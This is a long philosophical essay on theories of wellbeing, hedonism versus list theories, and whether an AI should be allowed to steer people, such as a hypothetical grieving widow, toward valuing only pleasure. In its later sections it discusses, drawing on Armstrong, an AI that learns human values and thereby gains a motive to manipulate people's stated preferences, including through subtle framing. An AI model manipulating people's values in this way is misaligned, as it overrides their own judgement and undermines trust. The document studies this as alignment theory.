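A life in the experience machine has plenty of pleasure and little else. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer considers the opposite, a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain but any amount of knowledge, friendship and freedom. If wellbeing is an equally weighted sum, a life with 1,000 units of pain and 5,000 units of these goods scores 4,000, while a comfortable life with 500 units of pleasure and 1,000 units of the other goods scores only 1,500.

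Many people find this hard to believe. Pummer suggests that there must be some limit on how good a life with no pleasure and enough pain can be, whatever else it contains. Hedonism implies such a limit. A pluralist who wants one has to change how a life's goods and bads are combined into an overall score, and Pummer argues that each way of doing so has a drawback.

She might apply the limit only to lives above some threshold of pain. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and a pleasureless life at or above it can never score more than 50. Compare two pleasureless lives, one with 99.9 units of pain and the other with 100, each with a million units of knowledge and friendship. The first scores nearly a million and the second at most 50, although they differ only by a tiny amount of pain. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. The multiplying rule has the same fault, because a life with no pleasure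 scores zero while a life with the faintest pleasure can score as high as you like. Calling the threshold vague may not help, because some leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp cut-off somewhere.

She might instead cap what non-hedonic goods can add to any life. In Pummer's example, the cap is 1,000, and extra goods add less and less as a life approaches it. All four lives in the example are free of pain.

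| Life | Pleasure | Non-hedonic goods | What those goods add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from life Q to life P takes 195 more units and adds 699 to the score. Going from life W to life V takes almost 20 million more units and adds less than 0.01. Pummer finds it implausible that such a vast difference should hardly matter when a much smaller one matters so much.

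The cap still looks like the better option for a pluralist. It has odd results only for lives far richer than any human life, while a threshold could give very different scores to two people who feel almost the same. Hedonists who want to avoid preferring a very long oyster life to Haydn's need something similar. Pummer acknowledges that those who rank some pleasures above any amount of others face their own hypersensitivity problem. He also admits that we could set a matching limit for lives without rationality. Hedonism would violate that limit, since Porky's score can rise for as long as he keeps enjoying himself.

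An AI that used a weighted sum could justify any amount of pain in someone's life if it produced enough achievement, whereas with a cap, no achievement could make up for pain beyond a certain amount.

### What belongs on the list

Parfit discussed list theories in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. His examples of good things included moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Critics ask, as Moen does, what these things have in common, and they suspect that the list just records what philosophers happen to admire.

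Fletcher, whose own list has achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, replies that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. A hedonist can't give a deeper reason why pleasure is good, just as a pluralist can't for friendship. This is fair, but it still leaves Fletcher with six unexplained goods and the hedonist with only one. A pluralist could reduce the number by saying that everything on the list develops human nature, but if that is what makes each item good, she has only one basic good and is no longer a pluralist. A better reply is that a short list is no advantage if it leaves out something that matters.

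The weights are harder to defend, because nobody has found a way to work them out. Hedonists face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how many hours of mild headache are as bad as a minute of agony, but they can at least ask someone who has felt both. A pluralist can ask people how they would trade friendship against knowledge, but on an objective theory those answers may be mistaken. Anyone who writes an AI's objective as a weighted sum must still choose the weights, and must do so for people who would choose different ones.

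Another objection is that a list can include things a person doesn't care about. Suppose a clerk knows the town's drainage records by heart and finds them tedious. If knowledge is good for people, he seems to be better off for knowing them, which is hard to accept. Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for someone must be able to attract them, at least if they were rational and informed. Some pluralists reject this. They say a daughter's love may still be good for a man who is so depressed that he no longer cares about her.

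Satisfying a desire is not always good for a person either. Parfit imagined someone getting you addicted to a drug and giving you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with a strong desire for it and satisfy the desire at once, and neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. You have many more satisfied desires, but your life is no better. Parfit ended the appendix by suggesting that hedonists and list theorists might each have half the truth. On this view, a person's good consists of engaging in things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting to, and neither the activity nor the enjoyment has much value alone.

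Fletcher and Lin offer related replies. Fletcher argues that nobody can be alienated from the goods on his list, because each already involves caring. You can't be friends with someone who means nothing to you, or achieve something without trying to. This works for friendship, but knowledge need not involve caring, which may be why it is missing from his list. On Lin's subjective list theory, the clerk gains nothing from his drainage records until he takes an interest in them.

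Even on these replies, the widow could lose something good if her AI stopped her caring about her husband. On Parfit's suggestion, and on Lin's theory if deep personal relations are on the list, a future in which she loves him contains a good that the contented future lacks. She would lose that good even though she no longer cared about it, but her new contentment might be worth more.

### What professional philosophers think

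David Bourget and David Chalmers put both questions to professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which had nearly 1,800 respondents. About 13 per cent said they would enter the experience machine, and about 77 per cent said they would not. On wellbeing, a little over half accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory. Just under a fifth favoured desire satisfaction, and about a tenth favoured hedonism or a similar view on which only experience counts.

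The two questions measure different things. A hedonist might refuse to enter the machine because other people need her, and a pluralist might enter it because she thinks reality is good for people but pleasure is better. Favouring an objective list theory does not necessarily mean accepting pluralism either, since a list can have only one item.

Philosophers may not be better than other people at judging such cases. Löhr's *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* presented evidence that they are not immune to the biases that affect everyone else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that philosophers answered different versions of the scenario only slightly more consistently than laypeople did. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way. Many philosophers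 also learned about the machine from textbooks that present it as a refutation of hedonism, so their answers are not independent of one another. The poll is therefore good evidence that hedonism is a minority view among people who have studied the arguments, but much weaker evidence that hedonism is wrong. A designer who built hedonism into an AI would be siding with that minority.

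## Could careful reflection turn a person into a hedonist?

The philosopher Peter Singer joined that minority late in his career. He had long been a preference utilitarian, who thought we ought to satisfy the preferences of everyone affected as far as we can, whatever those preferences are for. In the interview *Twenty Questions*, he says he still considered himself one, with some doubts, when he began writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), a reply to critics, he and de Lazari-Radek called themselves hedonistic utilitarians.

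Singer became a hedonist without being drugged or pressured. If his reasons were good, other careful people might follow him, and an AI that tried to work out what careful people would want might arrive at hedonism too.

### Singer's reasons

Singer's earlier view of morality fitted well with counting preferences. He told the Institute of Art and Ideas, in *Mapping morality* (2022), that for many years after studying at Oxford he agreed with his supervisor, R. M. Hare. Hare held that a moral judgement is a prescription we are willing to apply to everyone in similar circumstances, including ourselves if we were in their place. To imagine being in someone's place, we have to take on that person's preferences.

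Singer also accepted David Hume's view that every reason for action starts from a desire. In HuffPost's *How To Do Good*, he recalls that he grew uncomfortable with this view but struggled to find strong enough grounds to reject it. Then he read a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*, exchanged emails with Parfit, and concluded that there are objective reasons for action, which do not depend on what anyone wants.

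De Lazari-Radek's criticism of preference utilitarianism drew on Sidgwick, who also gave the book its title. As de Lazari-Radek and Singer explain, he used "the point of view of the universe" for an objective standpoint that he thought we could reach by reasoning. Going by the *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe* and their later reply, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Reasons for action do not have to start from desires.
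2. Reason tells us to count each individual's good equally.
3. This principle does not settle what is good for anyone, and wanting something is not enough to make it good.
4. When we reflect on what is ultimately desirable, we find only conscious experiences, with pleasures counting as good and pains as bad.
5. So we ought to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

A pluralist could accept the first three steps. Parfit, who convinced Singer of the first step, thought hedonists might have only half the truth about what is good for people. So the case for hedonism depends on the fourth step, which is Sidgwick's invitation to reflect and see whether we agree.

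Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that their account of pleasure has problems that need more work. They once took neuroscience to show that pleasure is a "hedonic gloss" that the brain puts on sensations, rather than a sensation itself. Crisp has since persuaded them that the gloss might itself be a feeling. If so, they would have to explain why only this feeling has value, and what to tell someone who does not want it. If they instead define the gloss as whatever makes us want an experience, they return to the attitude account.

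In theory, their hedonism applies even to trivial choices. They hold that someone who knowingly picks the sorbet she likes less does something wrong, though not very wrong, because she brings less pleasure into the world. But their hedonism did not lead to hedonic collapse in their own lives. Both are parents, and they write that any normal parent loves her children and will make sacrifices for them without hesitation.

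### Looking inward at pleasure

In *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*, circulated in 2010, Neil Sinhababu defends something like the fourth step. He thinks that someone feeling pleasure can notice that it is good, just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette had argued in her 2008 dissertation, *Normative Qualia and Robust Moral Realism*, that this goodness is part of how pleasure feels and does not depend on anyone's approval.

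Sinhababu's wider argument starts from the fact that people disagree deeply about morality. When two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. He infers that the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, except for introspection about pleasure. He concludes that we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up our other moral beliefs.

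The best reply is that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The modest claim is that there is nothing wrong with pleasure as such and that we often come to want it, which hardly anyone denies. The ambitious claim is that more pleasure is always better, that being indifferent to any pleasure is a mistake, and that no state of mind is worth having without pleasure. Introspection may support the modest claim, but the ambitious one is about how to treat pleasure throughout our lives, and we can't learn that by attending to a feeling. A person might know exactly how pleasant a million years of bliss would be and still prefer a short, easy life to the hard work needed to get it.

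Introspection also can't show that pleasure is the *only* good. Someone who notices that her pleasure is good hasn't yet learned whether knowledge is good too. Sinhababu needs the argument from disagreement to rule out other goods, but careful people also disagree about what introspection shows. Many pluralists have presumably examined their own pleasures as closely as hedonists have. If disagreement discredits our beliefs about friendship, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit the claim that pleasure is the only good.

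The argument also assumes that some moral theory is correct for everyone. Without that assumption, two people who want different things from life may be answering different questions, and neither has to be wrong. A hedonist could still adopt pleasure as her own aim, but she could not claim that a pluralist was mistaken.

Introspection is more persuasive about pain. Hedonists sometimes reverse the experience machine and imagine one that produces unbearable agony for years. This would clearly be terrible for the person inside, and giving her true beliefs or loyal friends would do little to help. But even if pain alone can make a life awful, it doesn't follow that pleasure alone can make one good, because the two may not be symmetrical. Singer and de Lazari-Radek cite Adam Shriver, who argues that pleasure and pain occur in very different places in the brain and affect motivation differently.

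### Explaining away the other values

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why we would hold it whether or not it was true. In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street made one against belief in objective moral truths. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and she argued that it would have done so even if those values were false.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek think this undermines a great deal of common-sense morality, but they make an exception for universal benevolence. Helping strangers at a cost to ourselves would usually have reduced our ancestors' chances of having descendants, so evolution is unlikely to explain why we think we should do it. Their main target is egoism, the view that each of us should do whatever is best for ourselves. Crisp objects that evolution would have produced people who favour their relatives, not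 egoists, as in the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that looking after ourselves nearly always helps us pass on our genes. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive.

That dispute is about whose good matters. To show what the good is, a hedonist has to use the same argument against friendship, knowledge and achievement. She can easily tell an evolutionary story about why we value them. Friends defended one another, curious people learned where the water was, and successful hunters attracted mates. If we would value these things whether or not they were good in themselves, our valuing them is poor evidence that they are.

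But the pluralist's earlier reply applies here too, since evolution can explain our attraction to pleasure just as easily. Crisp points out that evolution presumably also explains our ability to do arithmetic, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that bad arithmetic would have got our ancestors killed, while false moral beliefs would not. But by that test, our belief that pleasure is good is as doubtful as our belief that friendship is good. The hedonist has to return to introspection to defend it, so the debunking argument cannot add much for anyone who doubts the argument from introspection.

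Some non-hedonic goods are also hard to debunk. A widow's attachment to her dead husband does little to spread her genes, and neither does an interest in prime numbers. A debunker can call these by-products of attachments and interests that were once useful. But Crisp says much the same about universal benevolence, which he thinks we could see as an extension of the concern for others that evolution produced. If being a by-product discredits the widow's attachment, it may also discredit benevolence, the principle Singer and de Lazari-Radek most want to keep.

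### The appeal of a simple theory

Singer and de Lazari-Radek also think hedonistic utilitarianism has an advantage over the pluralism of W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who held that we have several basic duties. When Ross's duties conflict, we can only judge case by case which is weightier, whereas a hedonistic utilitarian can in principle work out the answer.

Crisp objects that hedonists also have two things to weigh, namely pleasure and pain. Sidgwick's answer was that pain is just a negative quantity of pleasure, as cold might be a low temperature, and the formula that adds up h(t) over a life relies on this. If Shriver is right that they are separate, a hedonist needs an exchange rate. Let P be the total pleasure in a life, N the total pain, and r the amount of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of pain:

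W = P − rN

Suppose a life has P = 30 and N = 5. A hedonist who sets r at 1 scores it 25 and thinks it well worth living, while one who sets r at 10 scores it −20 and thinks it worse than no life at all. They agree about how every moment of it felt, so further facts about the feelings may not settle the matter. Singer and de Lazari-Radek admit they are not sure they have an adequate answer. Hedonism may still be simpler than a theory with six basic goods, but someone who became a hedonist to avoid arbitrary weights would still have to choose a value for r.

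It is also unclear why a simpler theory of wellbeing should be more likely to be true. In science, we prefer the simpler of two theories when both explain the observations equally well. If our judgements about particular lives count as the observations, hedonism explains some of them badly, such as the judgement that something is wrong with the life of Nozick's deceived man. A hedonist can say that we should ignore those judgements, but she needs a reason, such as a debunking argument, before she can appeal to simplicity.

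Some people may be drawn to simple theories of wellbeing because they expect that everybody could eventually accept the true theory. Hedonism then looks like a good candidate, since its only ingredient is pleasure, which everyone already likes. But this supports hedonism only if such a theory exists.

### Small changes, each one welcome

A person might also become a hedonist without considering any argument. Suppose a treatment lets people adjust their own moods, and a woman uses it to stop dreading Sunday evenings. She then makes solitude pleasant, so that she isn't lonely when her friends are away, and later finds that she sees them less and doesn't mind. Each adjustment makes the next more attractive, until all she wants is to go on feeling as she does.

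People who defend wireheading sometimes argue that it would be irrational to welcome the early steps towards it and refuse the last. They note that no sharp line separates treating depression from wireheading, and they say the woman who is one step away can see clearly that she should take it. But two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as a child and an adult do.

The argument also depends on who is judging. Suppose the widow changes herself in three steps. As before, p is the pleasure in her future minus the pain, and k is the amount of non-hedonic goods. She always gives p a weight of 1, but each step also lowers the weight she gives k.

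| Step | Her weight on k | Before the step | After the step | Her score before | Her score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | p = 4, k = 7 | p = 6, k = 6 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.4 | p = 6, k = 6 | p = 7, k = 4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | p = 7, k = 4 | p = 8, k = 0 | 7.8 | 8 |

She approves of each step by the weights she has when she takes it. But by her original weights, the steps together take her from 11 to 8, so she would have refused them if offered them all at once. By those weights, she would also have stopped after the first step.

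Someone with fixed values who prefers B to A and C to B should prefer C to A. That reasoning does not apply to the widow, because her values change between the comparisons. A hedonist can reply that her later judgements are better, since by then she knows what the contentment is like. This may be right about the first step, where she learns something and still cares about her husband as much as she did. It is less convincing about the last step, which she approves of mainly because she has stopped caring about him.

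### Asking what we would want if we knew better

Many philosophers distrust a person's present wants because these often rest on mistakes. Someone who wants to marry a man she thinks is honest might not want to if she knew he was a fraud. Idealisation means working out what a person would value if she were better informed and more consistent, and had time to reflect. On some theories, these idealised values are the best evidence of what is good for her, while on others they are what makes something good for her.

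*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the idea to everyone at once. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted an alternative to having programmers choose the goal, because an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

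If people who reflected in this way all became hedonists, an AI that followed the proposal would pursue pleasure alone. It could also claim to be doing what we would want, even if hardly anyone alive agreed. So it matters a great deal whether we should trust the outcome of reflection.

The usual account of careful moral reflection comes from John Rawls, who called its goal reflective equilibrium. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls wanted to correct distortions in people's initial judgements. We begin with the judgements we are most confident in, look for principles that fit them, and revise both until they agree. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters, but also that the deceived man's life is going badly, must give up one of these views to reach equilibrium.

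The result of reflection depends partly on which judgements we start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Joseph Raz, who saw no reason to start by excluding judgements we are unsure of. It gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality. If he includes only the judgements he is confident in, he may exclude the ones that would have improved his views. Sinhababu's argument from disagreement is a much stricter filter, since it excludes everything except pleasure, and anyone who starts from what remains is bound to arrive at hedonism.

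Singer reached hedonism by a different method. Sidgwick looked for self-evident principles, and the book defends his approach as an alternative to Rawls's. Someone who follows Sidgwick doesn't have to give any weight to her ordinary judgements about the deceived man, so she can more easily become a hedonist.

### Why simple values settle easily

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that reaching reflective equilibrium is not much of an achievement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he points out that very simple preferences reach it easily, as do completely flat ones. Someone who cares only about pleasure never has to choose between honesty and kindness, and someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts at all. Human preferences are messy and partly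 contradictory, and Armstrong sees no reason why they should become simple unless we discard many of them.

His *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes how that could happen. Reflection stops when a person's values no longer give her any reason to change them, so she judges the result only by the values she ends with, not those she began with. Suppose she is trying to reconcile her wish to preserve different cultures with her belief in individual freedom. This is difficult, but it becomes easy if at any point she drops one of the two, out of tiredness or by mistake. Nothing in the process is then likely to bring that value back.

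A pluralist has many such conflicts to resolve, and could mistakenly drop a value each time. Mistakenly adding a value is less likely to last, because a hedonist who started to value knowledge for its own sake would have a new conflict to resolve. So even if hedonism is false, long reflection with a few mistakes could often end in hedonism.

Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose we give hedonism a 10 per cent chance of being true, then learn that a careful person has come to accept it through reflection. If reflection would lead people to hedonism 90 per cent of the time when it is true and only 5 per cent of the time when it is false, we should raise our estimate to about 67 per cent. If reflection would lead people to hedonism 60 per cent of the time even when it is false, because reflection settles so easily on simple values, we should raise our estimate only to about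 14 per cent.

Armstrong goes further and suggests that it counts against reflective equilibrium if people who start with very different values end up with similar ones, since the process must be ignoring most of what they cared about. This seems too strong. Children who give different wrong answers to a sum will agree once they learn to add, and we don't object that their earlier answers were lost. People can come to agree because they have all found the truth or because they have all lost the same things, and we have to look at how they reached agreement to tell which.

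In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong uses the lotus-eaters from Homer's *Odyssey* as an example of people who have followed hedonism to its conclusion. They are drowsily content and do not want to change, so their values are stable. One reader objected that their stability is not the problem, since alternating between this and some other empty way of life would be just as bad. That is fair, but it also means that hedonists cannot cite stability in their favour.

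### Mahatma Armstrong

Armstrong had earlier described how extrapolating his own values might go wrong, in a scenario he later called "Mahatma Armstrong". He starts by wanting to be more altruistic. The second version of him is perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals, and the third cares equally about every sentient creature. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to everything alive. The fifth finds life hard to define too, because of viruses, and values all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. The sixth sees beauty in everything and so values everything. The seventh notices that living things eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep whatever is left in permanent stasis.

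Each Armstrong approves of the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. Armstrong argues that the seventh set of values deserves no special respect just because it developed from his own, though he does not claim that such a sequence is likely. Torture could also get him to accept almost any values, and he would not trust those either. He imagines someone objecting that he would reach these values himself if he knew more and had control over his motives. He replies that now he knows where this process leads, he had better change it.

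But the steps are not examples of careful thinking, as readers of the post pointed out. The lack of a sharp boundary around sentience doesn't imply that a rock matters as much as a dog. "Worthwhile things" just means things worth valuing, so the fifth Armstrong has not specified what to value. A hedonist would have stopped before then, because rocks feel no pleasure or pain. Better reasoning might have avoided the whole disaster, in which case the example counts against careless extrapolation much more than against reflection itself.

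But the later versions of Armstrong would have to notice the mistakes. One reader imagined showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. The person can't answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and then he has to say which ways of making him smarter are safe.

Armstrong's remedy is to tie the process to its starting point. In his 2019 interview, he suggests that each later self must satisfy the earlier ones, including the first, and that we might also give some weight to future selves we now consider reasonable. In the post on stopping, he proposes penalising the process for straying too far from the starting values, although he admits that nobody has defined them precisely.

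This would protect the widow from her third step, but it might also keep people from learning anything that upset them. One of Armstrong's readers compared him to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because women might be next. That man would have been horrified by where the argument led, and he would have been wrong. A rule that let his first reaction veto the argument would have kept him from changing his mind. Singer might also have failed such a test if he had seen the claim about sorbet when he was a young student of Hare.

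Another reader suggested letting the first and last Armstrongs argue. If the first is convinced, the last one's values count as his own. This seems better than a veto because it allows for surprising discoveries, but only if the last Armstrong is not allowed to manipulate the first. The two might disagree about what counts as manipulation.

### Different paths and different people

The order in which someone reads the arguments may also affect what she concludes. Two copies of the same woman, for example, might start with no firm views about wellbeing. One reads the debunking argument first and learns to distrust her intuitions, so she is unimpressed when she later reads about the deceived man. The other reads about the deceived man first and is so sure that his life is going badly that she rejects the debunking argument. Both may be well informed, consistent, unhurried and in reflective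 equilibrium.

If this can happen, there is no single answer to what the original woman would value on reflection. We could pick one order of arguments as the right one, average over many, or act only on what all the copies agree about. But she might care about these choices too, and different versions of her might choose differently. Idealisation was meant to reveal what she really values, but she, or whoever does the idealising, still has a decision to make. Someone who believes there is a correct theory of wellbeing can say that at most one copy has found it, but still needs a way to tell which.

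Different people's values start further apart than those of two copies of one person. Nature, literature and democracy matter to one reader of Armstrong's post on stopping, but this reader would not mind if future people replaced them all with something incomprehensible, as long as those people were happy and did not suffer much. Other people would see that as a catastrophe. Each side could make its values more consistent without moving any closer to the other.

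In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to hold the correct ethical view and be motivated to act on it, even in a society with far more resources for reflection than ours. They put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. Philosophers have had centuries to consider hedonism, and only about a tenth of those in the 2020 survey favoured it or something close to it. So far there is little evidence for convergence on hedonism, though longer reflection might persuade the other philosophers.

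### Discovering hedonism and being changed into a hedonist

For someone to discover that hedonism is true, her reasons for believing it need to depend on whether it is true. A pill that made people hedonists would work just as well if hedonism were false. But she can check the steps of an argument, and other people can point out mistakes in it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek changed their minds on several points in reply to critics. Hooker persuaded them that they were wrong about when we should feel guilty, and Crisp persuaded them that they may have misread the research on pleasure. People who respond to objections like this are more likely to notice if their main argument fails, although that argument could still be wrong.

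It also matters whether she has gained information or a new motive. Suppose someone gives her an accurate memory of perfect contentment. She now knows how good it feels, but she may still turn it down, just as people can believe that heroin feels wonderful and not want any. If the memory comes with a craving and she then changes her mind, the craving alone may be the reason. To find out, we could give her the memory without the craving and see whether she still changed her mind.

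Someone who has discovered that friendship has no value of its own should also be able to explain why it seemed valuable. She can explain this best if she still feels inclined to value it, as Singer presumably does when he thinks about his children. If she is right, people who start from other values and encounter the arguments in a different order should tend to reach the same view, even if they haven't discarded every judgement that counts against it.

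Moral anti-realists, who deny that any moral theory is correct for everyone, would say that reflection cannot discover that hedonism is true for everyone. They can still distinguish a change that grows out of what a person cares about from one that merely happens to her. A woman who has always cared most about how people feel might decide that this was all she ever cared about, and see the resulting view as her own. On their view, hedonism would then be right for her, but she would have no reason to expect anyone else to agree.

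Suppose, finally, that the AI makes the widow content and then shows her Sinhababu's argument, which convinces her. Her agreement is very weak evidence for the argument, because she has lost the attachment that might have made her doubt it. It would be much stronger evidence if she had accepted the argument while she still missed her husband. She could then also have decided for herself whether to ask the AI to make her content.

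## The case for forbidding an AI to narrow human values to pleasure

Suppose the widow asks the AI to make her permanently content, and says she won't mind if she stops caring about anything except how she feels. Whether the AI may agree depends on how much we have forbidden. A ban on steering stops it from pushing people towards hedonism by using drugs, flattering them or choosing which arguments they see. Under that ban, it may still do as she asks if it did nothing to prompt her. A ban on helping people make this change would require it to refuse. If it also had a duty to prevent the change, and she found a surgeon willing to do it, the AI would have to stop the surgeon.

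An AI can comply with either ban by doing nothing, but a duty to prevent human values from narrowing to pleasure would require it to know what people are doing to their own minds and be able to interfere.

Yudkowsky drew similar lines in *Devil's Offers* (2008), a response to the science fiction of John C. Wright. He once thought that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked, but he came to see this as a mistake because one moment of weakness can do permanent damage. Suppose the AI's offer is always open, and the widow has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of being desperate enough to accept. Over 50 years, the chance that she accepts at least once is 1 − 0.9999^18,250, or about 84 per cent.

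This is a good reason for the AI not to keep offering. It is a weaker reason to refuse her, because a waiting period might work almost as well. If she had to ask again exactly a month later, and her desperate days were independent of one another, the chance would fall to about 1 in 5,500. In grief, desperate days aren't independent, so the real chance would be higher and the wait should probably be longer.

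### The authority of present values

The futurist Greg Stock once predicted that real scientific discovery could not compete with pills that simulated its joy, because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky told him that he would never take such a pill, and Stock was surprised that anyone would refuse. In his essay about the exchange, Yudkowsky explains that a discovery has its full value for him only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He judges the pill by that standard, which he holds now, and not by how satisfied he would be after taking it.

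He also cares whether people reach a happy state through their own efforts. It would matter to him if an outside power had arranged their lives, even if they never found out, and he thinks this becomes important once agents can adjust people's futures without their knowledge.

The case for a ban on steering doesn't depend on who is right about wellbeing. A hedonist can believe the pill would be good for Yudkowsky whether or not he wants it, and still accept that the widow's present values have authority over what others do to her.

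The same authority makes a ban on helping harder to defend. If the widow has thought about it for a year and still wants the change, an AI that refuses overrides her present values. The argument supports refusal only when her request conflicts with what she cares about the rest of the time, as a request made at three in the morning might.

### Steering that looks like conversation

An AI could end up steering people even if nobody designed it to. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an AI that learns its values from people already has some values while it is learning, and how these can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns. For example, an AI that already aims mostly at pleasure will do better by its current values if people say that pleasure is all they want. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

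The manipulation could be very slight. In *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone with no opinion about liposuction. She will come to oppose it if the AI begins its description with lazy people who cheat, but not if it begins with efficient people who optimise. He suggests that the AI should work out what she would think in futures where it had not influenced her, but admits that he has not fully defined those futures.

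Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what we should say when a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing are the same thing. We treat talking as harmless because at present nobody can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes. This is one reason he doubts, in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, that forbidding coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation would be enough.

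He prefers to keep the values an AI works out for someone close to those she started with. Hedonistic utilitarianism is his example of a theory that resolves people's contradictory values by ignoring vast parts of them. To apply the requirement, we need to measure how far apart two sets of values are. The discussion under the post on stopping includes a suggestion. If U is a person's present values and V is some other set, the distance is what she would lose, by her present values, if someone with the other values chose for her:

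distance from U to V = U(the plan U ranks highest) − U(the plan V ranks highest)

The widow's three steps gave her four possible futures, from p = 4 and k = 7 at the start to p = 8 and k = 0 at the end. The best of them scores 12 by her original, equal weights. A hedonist would choose the last, which scores 8 by the same weights, so hedonism's distance from her values is 4.

But the distance depends on what the AI can do. If it could offer the widow p = 100 and k = 0, the distance from hedonism would shrink to zero. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues more generally that agents who inherit all our complicated values need not create a complicated future. Keeping the AI close to the widow's values protects her attachment only if no amount of pleasure would make her give it up.

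Her present values also may not settle a new kind of case. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that it can be unclear how to extend our concepts after more extreme changes. If the AI could talk to the widow in her husband's voice, she might not know whether listening continued her attachment to him or replaced it.

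### Moral changes we now welcome

If people's current values have authority, then slaveholders' values also had authority in their time. An AI that protected everyone's values in 1750 might have prevented changes that nearly everyone now welcomes.

Yudkowsky answers in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that we can only recognise an improvement by a standard we already have. People abandon an old rule because of a higher one. Many people who turned against slavery already believed that cruelty was wrong, and came to see that this applied to slaves. In a modern example from *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, Singer's arguments persuaded a reader to give equal consideration to everyone's interests. On this view, respecting people's present values includes respecting the standards by which they would revise them.

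This is a good answer, but it also allows people to become hedonists. Singer became one because of arguments he found convincing by standards he already held, so if we allow the abolitionist's change of mind, we have to allow his. The ban on steering can therefore only stop an AI from changing people's minds in ways that bypass their own standards. It cannot require the AI to keep people pluralists or to hide Sidgwick's arguments from them.

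Some slaveholders may have had no higher standard that condemned slavery, and the answer fails for them. But we could overrule them for the sake of the slaves, a reason that doesn't apply to the widow's grief.

Armstrong adds that wanting to grow morally is different from wanting an AI to follow the values that result. An AI could leave a woman free to become a hedonist while still giving some weight to what she used to care about. That would protect her if the change was a mistake, but if it wasn't, the AI would be acting partly on values she no longer held.

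### How much an AI could leave out

*Value is Fragile* also makes the much stronger claim that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't mind repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of helping a friend but doesn't care whether the friend exists. He thinks losing even one such value could ruin everything, though he doesn't think every loss would.

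Yudkowsky says that he is stating a conclusion and leaving most of the argument to his other posts. A hedonist will reject that conclusion, because she sees nothing wrong with the replayed experience if it stays pleasant. Pluralists may also doubt that values are so fragile. A comment under *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to. Friendship might similarly survive under an AI that pursued only pleasure, at least while friendship remained a good way to produce pleasure.

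Armstrong is more optimistic about mixtures. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, he imagines an AI that maximises

U = q·Uₚ + (1 − q)·Uₕ

where Uₚ measures how far people get what they prefer and Uₕ measures their pleasure. He thinks that none of the outcomes would be really bad for any q between 5 and 95 per cent. At 5 per cent, the AI would still follow people's preferences when this didn't make them unhappy. This would probably save most friendships, but not the widow's grief, since the grief is what makes her unhappy.

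### Nobody left to regret it

People often find out that a decision was bad by regretting it, but they may not regret a decision that damages their values. Yudkowsky warns that if we damage our values in the wrong place, they will not return, because there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back". For example, a mind that replays one experience because it no longer values variety will never complain of boredom.

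The widow would be in the same position after her third step. She would say she was content whether the change had been right or wrong, so her saying it is no evidence either way. An AI that surveyed the people it had changed could find them all satisfied without learning whether it had made a mistake. A hedonist can answer that the widow's contentment was never meant as evidence, because it is what makes the change good for her. That may be true, but the hedonist needs some other argument for hedonism before giving this answer.

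The same reasoning applies to recovery from addiction. A woman who has stopped drinking may lose all desire to drink and never regret stopping. If we ignore the widow's contentment because she has lost the values that might have led her to object, it seems we must ignore this woman's contentment too.

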